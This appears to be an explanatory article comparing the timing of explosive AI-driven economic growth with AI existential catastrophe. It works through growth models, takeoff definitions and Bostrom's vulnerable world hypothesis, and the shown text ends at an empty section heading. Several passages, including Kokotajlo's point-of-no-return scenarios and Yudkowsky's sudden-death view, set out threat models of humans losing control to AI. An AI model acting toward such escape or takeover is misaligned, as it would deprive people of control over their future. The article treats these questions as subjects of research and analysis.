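# Explosive economic growth and existential risk from AI: which could come first

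## What the question is and where it came from

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might make the world economy grow many times faster than it ever has. It might also cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers who take both possibilities seriously disagree about how the two are connected and which would come first.

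One claim is that the growth would itself cause the catastrophe. An economy that doubled every two or three years would produce new weapons, industries and concentrations of power faster than any government has ever had to handle. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a new economic order and pace of change that could arrive over five to twenty years without AI far beyond human ability. The other claim is that people could lose control of the future to AI while the economic statistics still looked ordinary.

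In the first claim, AI speeds up economic growth and that growth causes the catastrophe, so the speed-up has to come first. In the second, advances in AI cause faster growth and loss of control by separate routes, so either could come first. The difference matters for policy. Rules that kept AI out of most workplaces would hold growth down in both cases. They would also lower the risk if the first claim is right, but they might do little to lower it if the second is right, because the systems in laboratories would keep improving.

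### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The International Monetary Fund expects it to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) puts the average since 1900 at about 3% a year.

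Tom Davidson wrote that summary and the long study it is based on for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), defines explosive growth as GWP growth of more than 30% a year. A "growth explosion" is the onset of such growth.

Percentages like these are easier to grasp as doubling times. At a steady annual rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years:

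| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.3 times the start |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

Explosive growth is different from super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising instead of staying constant, as it does in exponential growth. An economy that grows by 2% one year, 3% the next and 4% the year after is growing super-exponentially, but its growth is still nowhere near explosive. In the historical estimates that Davidson uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so it was super-exponential over thousands of years without ever being explosive. Even a sustained rise in the growth rate would therefore not by itself mean that an explosion had begun.

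### How growth became the yardstick for AI

Forecasters needed a way to tell when AI had "taken off", meaning that it had gone from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence*, classified takeoffs by how long they last. Slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, pointed out that the criteria for saying that a takeoff has occurred remained ambiguous.

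In February 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test for whether an AI takeoff is slow or fast that requires only data on gross world product (GWP). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Christiano thought output was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones. A slow takeoff in this sense would be normal by historical standards. AI Impacts looked for times when GWP doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found candidates only before 3000 BC.

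"Slow" is a misleading word here. A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano himself, covers the simplest case, in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is held at 1 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a single year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output would more than make up the difference, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI alone would add roughly 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and then 100% to world output in successive years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the total would grow by only about half in the four years before the first one-year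 doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast even with 3% annual growth in human output.

Real economies are messier, and the comment lists complications in both directions. It also reports that Christiano had raised his probability of fast takeoff from 30% in 2018 to 40–50%, with most of that probability on worlds close to the boundary. The test is clear, but it may be a poor guide to how dangerous a takeoff would be, because small differences in AI's growth can change the result.

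Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, used economic growth to define the arrival of transformative AI. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the term means software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In practice, that means software that makes growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra deliberately left out what the software looks like inside, to focus on what a funder should care about and avoid arguments over whether it would be one program or many, or whether it could have feelings. Cotra admitted that this made the definition somewhat less concrete.

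The most quoted definition of transformative AI includes a condition that later arguments tend to skip. The software has to cause a tenfold acceleration in growth, *assuming* that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. On that wording, AI could already be transformative while GWP still grew at 3%, because companies were slow to adopt it. Growth forecasters call this gap a deployment lag, the time between AI becoming able to do something and the effect showing in the world. Without the assumption, AI would count as transformative only once growth had exploded.

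Cotra had estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson examined whether economics gave strong reasons to think these estimates were too high. The study relied on the link between AI and growth. If GWP grew at about 3% a year until 2100, there would be no explosive growth, and so no transformative AI this century. Davidson found no strong economic reasons to think the estimates were too high, and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

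Researchers still use this yardstick. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the prospect of GWP growth above 30% a year with the view of economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* looks for signs of an AI-driven transformation in twelve economic indicators, three of which come from a list the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021. The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over leading indicators, which it considers more speculative.

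### Kokotajlo's objection

In December 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should try to forecast the point of no return instead of GDP growth. This is the time after which they have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, even if no harm is yet visible. It might come years before economic growth picks up.

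The argument starts from causes. A jump in world growth would almost certainly be an effect of AI. Kokotajlo considered other candidates, such as space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, and thought none of them likely to do it within twenty years. An AI-caused point of no return would be an effect of AI too. Each therefore has a date at which AI first gains the necessary abilities, and a delay before those abilities have their effect. Call the dates *c* and the delays *d*. Control goes first if

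*c*(control) + *d*(control) < *c*(growth) + *d*(growth).

The abilities that would let AI escape human control may differ from those that would let it speed up the whole economy, and the delays between gaining those abilities and each outcome may differ too. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two events to arrive together, which seems right, because they have to argue that both the abilities and the delays nearly match. But this reasoning doesn't show which event comes first. That requires estimates of both sets of abilities and both delays, and Kokotajlo's routes to an early loss of control and Christiano's reasons for expecting growth first are, in effect, competing guesses at them. Kokotajlo calls his own arguments inconclusive and allows that the point of no return could come as growth accelerates, or years afterwards.

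Kokotajlo compared using trends in gross world product (GWP) to predict the timing of AI to predicting fossil fuel use by extrapolating the world's temperature. Although GWP is concrete and easy to measure, Kokotajlo would rather have a vague measure of the right thing. Kokotajlo agreed that the stock market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than GWP.

The two sides were also sometimes arguing about different sizes of change. Kokotajlo claimed that control could be lost before the economy grows "noticeably faster than usual", a much lower bar than 30% a year. If that is right, control would also be lost before any growth explosion. But a loss of control that came before a growth explosion could still come after growth had risen to 8% or 10%, which would give plenty of warning.

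### Why nobody may notice a point of no return

A couple of months earlier, Kokotajlo had explained in the essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* why the point of no return matters more than the takeover itself. The essay draws on Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's entire potential. Ord advises focusing more on the time when people can still act than on the time when the disaster happens. With climate change, for instance, the two may be far apart.

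Kokotajlo gave three examples in which it is already too late although no AI governs anything:

- A laboratory has a superhuman AI that it has not released. Nobody knows how to make such a system safe, rival developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger. The actual conquest might take years more.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and are improving much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. They make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
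- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government or company will take the risk seriously, even though AI is not very capable at anything else.

In each of these examples, people lose options they once had, but nothing happens that a newspaper would report as the loss of the future. The second example also makes the two claims harder to separate, because the profits from AI help remove the chance to act. Growth there is a cause as well as a symptom, though it need not be explosive.

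Kokotajlo added that influence might drain away over several years, or might already have started to. A reader's comment under the essay went further, arguing that a point of no return exists only relative to the actions people have available, and that it is a mistake to treat it as an event that happens on a date. The comment gave the example of a falling one-kilogram ball. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what is used to stop it. A net that can absorb a momentum of *X* works until *X*/9.8 seconds into the fall, and a stronger net works for longer. Kokotajlo accepted that the point is relative to some group of people and the influence they have now, but thought most readers already knew this.

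The reader had the stronger argument, at least for comparing the timing of two events. Statisticians could date a growth explosion to within a year or so. A point of no return is harder to date because it depends on a judgment about what people could still have done. Two well-informed observers might place it years apart because one thinks an international treaty was still possible and the other does not. It makes more sense to treat the point of no return as a period.

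### The possible orders

If growth explodes while people still have control, the yardstick works. In the tripling example above, AI adds 7% to world output in one year, 20% in the next and 50% in the one after that. Growth would therefore be clearly faster than in an ordinary boom for two or three years before output first doubled in a single year, which is little time to write a treaty. And if the first claim is true, the danger starts when the warning sign appears, so that would be a poor time to begin preparing.

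If people instead lose control first, anyone who waits for explosive growth before acting will wait too long, and will take ordinary growth figures as reassurance in the meantime. Kokotajlo had encountered this reasoning in several forms, including the argument that transformative AI must be at least five years away because its economic effects would otherwise be visible by now. A comment in a forum discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI* points out that missing economic effects are evidence against a takeoff that has large economic effects, but little evidence against one without them. A growth explosion might still follow the loss of control, and it could look like good news for a while.

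Explosive growth and an existential catastrophe might also come so close together that the order hardly matters. Growth statistics appear weeks or months after the period they cover, so they would confirm the growth too late for anyone to respond.

Only one of the two might ever happen. If explosive growth came without a catastrophe, people would argue over whether the danger had never been real or the precautions had worked, and GWP figures could not settle it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the opposite, a catastrophe without explosive growth. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he described a main scenario in which growth stays at about 5% a year until everyone dies at nearly the same time. On this view, growth is useless as a warning sign because the world economy tends to stay on trend until the end.

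It is also possible that neither happens. Davidson also found stagnation highly plausible, as population growth slows and new ideas become harder to find. In that case, people who watch growth and see no cause for alarm would be right. But up to any given date, GWP could follow the same path in this world as in one where people are about to lose control of AI or already have. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported on July 1, 2026 that its indicators showed no decisive evidence of transformation, which is compatible with every order described here. Telling these possibilities apart requires other evidence, about what AI systems can do and how long their effects take to arrive.

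## Growth theory: when AI makes growth explode, and what slows it

Growth theory can show what AI would have to do before the world economy could grow explosively, and what might hold growth back even after AI could do most jobs. It traces output to capital (such as machines and buildings), labor, and technology, which economists often call ideas.

Suppose workers earn 60% of all income and the owners of capital earn 40%. In the standard model, doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 32%, because the same people have to run twice as many machines. Doubling both capital and labor doubles output. People can invest output to build more machines but not to add workers, so the size of the workforce holds growth back however much they save.

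AI and robots that could do any job would remove this limit. A company could then buy labor as it now buys machines, and the economy could use its output to make more of everything production needs. Growth would depend on how much people invested and how fast factories could build, rather than on the birth rate.

Technology makes the effect stronger, because a bigger workforce includes more researchers. Human population growth once created a similar loop, in which more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recalls that the economist Michael Kremer found growth over the last million years to be roughly proportional to population, which fits the long super-exponential history described earlier. The loop weakened when people stopped turning higher incomes into larger families. If factories could produce labor,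 more output would again lead to more workers and more ideas.

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed what economists now call semi-endogenous growth theory, in which every advance makes the next one harder to find. The number *β* measures how much harder. If *β* is 3, research effort has to grow by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1% a year. If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth fades toward zero.

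*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this to AI. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers, just as population growth adds human researchers. Without those gains, the number of AI researchers is fixed in that model, and progress can't even stay exponential. Even with them, growth slows if AI never becomes able to do the hardest parts of research, because people become the limiting factor.

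### How strong the feedback has to be

The simplest equation for technology that helps to improve itself is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ.

Here *A* is the level of technology or AI ability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves, *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace, and *r* measures how strongly the current level affects the rate of improvement. Doubling *A* multiplies that rate by 2ʳ, so each doubling takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before.

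When *r* is below 1, each doubling of *A* takes longer than the last. At *r* = 0.5, it takes 1.4 times as long. *A* keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. At *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth.

When *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last by a fixed proportion. At *r* = 2, each takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. A graph of *A* would climb toward a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote, at that date, and mathematicians say that the equation has a singularity there. If *A* stands for AI's ability, this is the extreme form of an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI does AI research.

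If *A* initially grows at a rate *g*, the asymptote is 1/((*r* − 1)*g*) years away. With *g* at 100% a year, compounded continuously, that is 3.3 years for *r* = 1.3 and ten years for *r* = 1.1, while for *r* = 1 there is no asymptote. So a small error in *r* can move the date by years or eliminate it. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The usual view is that the equation might fit well for a while and then fail before that date.

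### The explosion condition

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) separates the sources of feedback that a single equation combines. It models an economy with several kinds of technology, in which progress in each can speed up research in the others. Davidson and colleagues find two feedback loops that reinforce each other. In the technological loop, better software and chips provide more AI labor for research on software and chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. They call such growth "explosive", which is a less demanding definition than world output growing by 30% a year.

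Their explosion condition is easiest to follow with four kinds of work that AI might take over: research on AI software, research on computer hardware, research for the general economy, and the production of goods and services. For these it comes to

*f*(software)/*β*(software) + *f*(hardware)/*β*(hardware) + *f*(general)/(*s* × *β*(general)) + *f*(goods) > 1.

Each *f* is the share of that kind of work that AI does, from 0 to 1. Each *β* measures diminishing returns, as above. Davidson and colleagues use 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the general economy, so progress in hardware has been by far the easiest to sustain. The symbol *s* is labor's share of income, about 0.6.

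The condition comes from following a small increase in AI labor, the total amount of work that AI can do, around the loops. AI labor depends on how much work the software gets out of each computation, how much computation a dollar of chips provides, and how much people spend on chips. Suppose AI labor rises by 1%.

- Effort in software research rises by *f* percent, which supports an improvement of *f*/1 percent in software.
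- In hardware research the same extra effort supports an improvement of *f*/0.2, or 5*f*, percent.
- General technology improves by *f*/3.1 percent. People invest part of the extra output in new capital, which raises output again, so the full gain in output is 1/0.6 times as large, or about 0.54*f* percent.
- In the production of goods, AI labor adds *f* percent to output once investment has caught up.

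If spending on chips keeps pace with output, all of these gains turn into more AI labor. Growth accelerates if they add up to more than the original 1%, because each round is then bigger than the last. If they add up to less, the rounds shrink toward zero.

With the same *f* wherever AI is at work, the thresholds follow directly:

| Where AI takes over work | Sum of the terms | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
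| Everywhere | 7.5*f* | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6*f* | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 5*f* | 20% |
| Software research alone | *f* | 100% |

These shares are surprisingly low because of hardware, which supplies 5 of the 7.5 in the top row. If diminishing returns in hardware were as steep as in software, with *β* at 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold would be 28% for automation everywhere and 50% for software and hardware research together. Hardware's *β* may not stay at 0.2, since chips could get harder to improve as they approach physical limits.

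Software research is the case that most concerns AI companies, because it needs no new factories. With *β* at 1, complete automation brings the sum to exactly 1, which is *r* = 1 in the simpler equation. AI would then improve its software just enough to keep the same percentage growth on a fixed stock of chips. If *β* were 1.2, the sum would be 0.83 and progress would slow down, but if it were 0.8, the sum would be 1.25 and software alone could sustain an explosion. Nobody knows *β* well enough to rule out either value.

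*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how shortages of human labor, computing power or data could weaken the self-improvement loop. For instance, AI companies use much of their computing power for experiments, so a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

A little automation in other sectors is enough to produce a singularity. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The sum is then about 1.3, of which hardware research contributes 0.25, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes this automation from the start, so it doesn't predict when AI will be able to do all software research. World output would not take off at the same time as the singularity, since effective computing power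 could grow very rapidly for some time while AI still did little of the economy's other work.

### Acceleration without an asymptote

Toby Ord's August 2026 paper shows that *A* can grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite, contrary to a common reading of these models. In the equation with *kA*ʳ, all growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical asymptote, but this is a quirk of the formula. If the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* × log *A*, for example, the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, yet *A* is finite at every date.

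When software research is at the threshold, with *β* equal to 1, and AI does all the work, software's growth rate is proportional to the number of chips. If companies double their chips every year for ordinary commercial reasons, that growth rate also doubles every year. Software then grows super-exponentially but does not become infinite in finite time.

In smooth equations, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity occupies only a narrow band of cases. The band becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round of AI improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one. Each generation adds a finite improvement, so reaching infinity by a fixed date would take infinitely many generations. They can fit only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough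 that the sum of all the generation times is finite.

Generations that last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet this test because they add up to two years, but the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on doesn't, because its sum grows without limit. How much each generation improves AI hardly matters. A fixed improvement each time is enough if the generations shorten fast enough, while even squaring AI's ability each time isn't enough if they shorten too slowly.

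Ord illustrates this with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, reaching a singularity after four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because manufacturing the chips takes time. After four years there have been five doublings, and the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year, with no singularity.

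A floor of this kind seems likely. Ord notes that some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's best chips. Designing a better way to train models takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but those gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would go from exponential growth at human speed, through a period of super-exponential growth, to much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and later level off as AI approached some upper limit.

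An explosion could still be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that a simple tenfold speed-up of AI research would produce a decade of progress each year. Steady economic growth of 35% a year would also be explosive without being super-exponential. The correction matters most when interpreting a result such as "a singularity within six years", because six years is when the equation breaks down, and real progress would have stopped following it before then.

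The correction also means that no short stretch of data can settle whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. For example, some index of AI ability might grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord shows that this pattern could continue forever without a singularity, though many readers of the economic models would take it as a sign that one was approaching.

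### Weak links

The explosion condition treats each *f* as fixed, so abundant AI labor can largely make up for a shortage of human labor. Economists worry about this assumption more than about generation times. Whether it's realistic depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. Formally, it's the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, each input keeps a constant share of total spending, which is what a fixed *f* means. Below 1, an input that becomes abundant gets so cheap that its share of spending falls.

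The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume an elasticity well below 1. Every task is then a weak link, meaning a task that output cannot do without, so that slow progress in it holds back the whole. Imagine a product that takes two equally important tasks, one done by AI and the other by people. At the start, output and the amount of each task are all 1. Then AI gets better at its task while people stay the same:

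| Amount of the AI task | Output, elasticity 0.3 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, nearly all the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement. After that, making AI better at what it already does adds almost no output. Output can grow much more only if machines take over the other task as well.

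Two kinds of evidence support a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. Studies of how easily capital replaces labor usually find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and in this model the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. The second, more striking kind comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on it even though they use far more. This is good evidence about machines that can do only some tasks, but weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly all of them.

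Jones and Tonetti use the model to estimate how much infinitely productive software would raise GDP. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Performing all its tasks in unlimited amounts would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by about 18% at an elasticity of 0.3.

That last figure could be higher, because the calculation holds fixed the amount of work that goes into everything else. Cognitive workers, who earn half of all labor income in the example, would now be free to do other work. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50%. Even that would be a one-time gain from an infinite improvement, far short of explosive growth.

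### Two simulated futures

Growth therefore continues only if machines keep taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over roughly 2% of the tasks still left to people each year. They also estimate that without further automation after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

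They then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas produce more automation. In one version, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. Growth starts at 2% a year and reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are just 13% richer than they would be with constant growth. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

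If such tasks exist, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the version that continues past trends, the paths to this slowdown and to an explosion stay almost identical for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell during that time which one the economy was on.

The slow version is also close to an explosion. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth in this model explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year, and they estimate the rate for private business at 1.7%. Just below the threshold, growth would still climb to 19% a year, but over a very long time.

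The estimate is rough. Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool from OpenAI to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. They call this measurement heroic. If automation had actually been half as fast as they measured, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

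These results come from the version of March 29, 2026. A new version followed in May, and the numbers have kept changing. In the February slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed growth rising to 2.4%, then 3.1%, then 4.3% if AI continued past trends. By May 1, the rates Jones marked along the same kind of path were 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.0%. The fast scenario, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reached 13% growth by 2040 instead of nearly 10%.

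The conclusion in the May slides was that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!" Jones also argues that weak links may bring AI's harms forward even as they delay its benefits.

### The argument over the pace of automation

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic of weak links but object to the choice of scenarios. Both simulations base their pace on past decades, with the computer industry as the fastest case. The results therefore can't include an economy in which AI and robots take over nearly all work within ten or fifteen years, however plausible that is.

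Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that little in the model is specific to AI. New ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, although companies would have a strong incentive to direct research at whatever was holding them back. The model doesn't separate AI ideas from other ideas, so AI can't specifically speed up its own development. It also has no digital workers whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. Coey concedes that it's far easier to suggest these additions than to build a model with them.

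In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and attributes almost all of the difference from Jones to when robots will match a typical person at general physical labor. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030, whereas Jones's slower scenario implies the 2040s or later. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once no weak link requires human labor. Energy and other physical limits might still slow growth, but machines could work on those too.

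The evidence for 2030 is thin. The post relies mainly on how quickly AI has improved at cognitive tasks, and claims that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. Jones's example of self-driving cars is evidence against that, because a driverless race showed they were possible more than twenty years ago, in 2005. But the objection to the simulations doesn't depend on 2030 being right. The model shows only that growth will be slow if automation is slow, so it can't rule out fast growth as long as fast automation is possible.

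Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their model, bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if tasks are automated fast enough. As AI labor gets more abundant, its share of spending falls, and so does each *f* in the explosion condition. New automation raises each *f* again, and an explosion requires that increase to keep up with the decline.

In Jones and Tonetti's production function, with an elasticity of 0.3 and AI already doing nearly all tasks, the share of tasks left to people has to fall by about 38% each time AI labor doubles to keep AI's share of spending from declining. If AI labor doubled every year, people would have to lose 38% of their remaining tasks every year. In the computer industry, among the fastest to automate, the figure has been about 4%. Fast enough automation can therefore overcome weak links mathematically, but the pace required is far outside past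 experience, at least if AI labor grows as quickly as proponents of this argument expect.

Other models suggest that automation might speed up by itself. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines use data to get better at tasks they don't yet do. As long as data don't lose their value too quickly, automation spreads toward 100% of tasks, even when each task is a weak link that can hold back the others. But this happens only in the limit, so the result doesn't give a date for it.

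Some work might stay with people for good. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last weak link will be checking what AI has done, and that even 1% of essential human oversight would stop a singularity. That's right about the singularity, but an economy could grow explosively for years before it reached the ceiling. Suppose that the human share of tasks fell from today's 19% to 1% and then stayed there, that workers moved to whatever tasks remained, and that machines did everything else in unlimited amounts. By Jones and Tonetti's production function, output per person would end up roughly 85 times as high as now. The average growth rate along the way would depend on how long it took:

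| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time to fall from 19% to 1% | Average growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 150 years | 3% a year |
| 4% | about 75 years | 6% a year |
| 20% | about 15 years | 35% a year |

These figures are upper limits, because nobody can build unlimited machines. But every row has the same elasticity, 0.3, and the same final 1% of tasks that only people can do, so the difference between ordinary growth and an explosion comes entirely from the pace of automation.

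Growth theory is therefore much better at identifying the conditions for explosive growth than at predicting its date. An explosion requires feedback strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns, and automation has to keep reaching new tasks or weak links will stop it. When that might happen depends on how quickly AI and robots learn the remaining work and how quickly people put them to use. Simulations such as *GATE* (2025) and calculations of how fast robot factories could multiply try to estimate that pace, but the models in this section have to assume it. Dates such as 2060, or six years after AI takes over software research, are only as reliable as that assumption.

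## Arguments that explosive growth would itself bring catastrophe

Growth models don't include wars, weapons or governments, so anyone who thinks that explosive growth would be catastrophic has to explain how. Researchers have proposed at least five ways. Growth could bring destructive inventions sooner, or bring them faster than institutions can manage them. It could let one country or company outgrow all the others, or leave governments and companies with little reason to serve people. It could also strain the environment beyond its limits.

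In each case capable AI is behind the growth, so it's easy to blame growth for harm that AI would do anyway. One way to separate the two is to imagine that AI became just as capable but measured output kept growing at 3% a year. If the danger would disappear, growth is causing it. If the danger would remain, growth only accompanies it, and holding growth down would give little protection.

### More inventions, some of them deadly

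*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which describes the world today, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

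Black balls could do their damage in four ways:

- Mass destruction might become easy. Bostrom imagines that making a nuclear bomb took only glass, metal and a battery. Enough people would want to use one, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, to destroy hundreds of cities.
- Powerful states might gain a strong reason to attack, for example if whoever struck first could wipe out the other side's missiles and submarines.
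- Millions of people might each profit from doing a little harm that adds up, as with greenhouse gases in a world where the climate was several times more sensitive to them.
- An invention might carry a hidden risk. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Bostrom counts it as lucky that they made this mistake and not one in the earlier calculation of whether an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

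Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is far less severe than an existential catastrophe, so even if the hypothesis is true, it would take a further argument to show that there is an existential risk. Bostrom thinks it's an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

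If growth comes from faster research, people make more discoveries each year, which raises the chance that they make a dangerous one. Dangerous discoveries may also become easier to use. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a burst of AI-driven research to make gene synthesis cheaper and reduce the expertise needed to make a bioweapon.

The hypothesis concerns how far technology advances, so it doesn't show that advancing faster is more dangerous. An economy growing at 1% a year would eventually reach the same black ball. Faster growth adds danger only if protection doesn't speed up as much as research. Suppose scientists can foresee a weapon ten years of research ahead, and the world needs five years to negotiate and build a defense. At today's pace, the defense is ready five years before the weapon. At ten times the pace, the weapon arrives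 after one year, and the world is exposed for four. But if the defense is itself an invention that takes ten more years of research than the weapon, speeding up all research tenfold cuts the exposed period from ten years to one.

The order of inventions may therefore matter more than the overall pace. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which can help even if every possible technology arrives in the end. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The policy depends on someone recognizing dangerous inventions in advance, and it can't solve the problem of a weapon that can never be defended against. AI also makes the policy harder to carry out, because a system that can design vaccines may be able to design pathogens.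 Still, most of the economy has nothing to do with pathogens or uranium, so governments could restrict such work and give up very little growth.

Most of these weapons would be just as dangerous if economic output stayed on its old trend. Engineering a pathogen takes a laboratory, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Projects of that size would barely change GWP.

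An economy a thousand times larger could build a thousand times as many nuclear warheads. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a full-scale nuclear war today would probably not cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but that a war fought with arsenals orders of magnitude larger might well cause one. Governments would have to want such arsenals, though. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has shrunk since, while the world economy has more than doubled.

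### Institutions that stay at human speed

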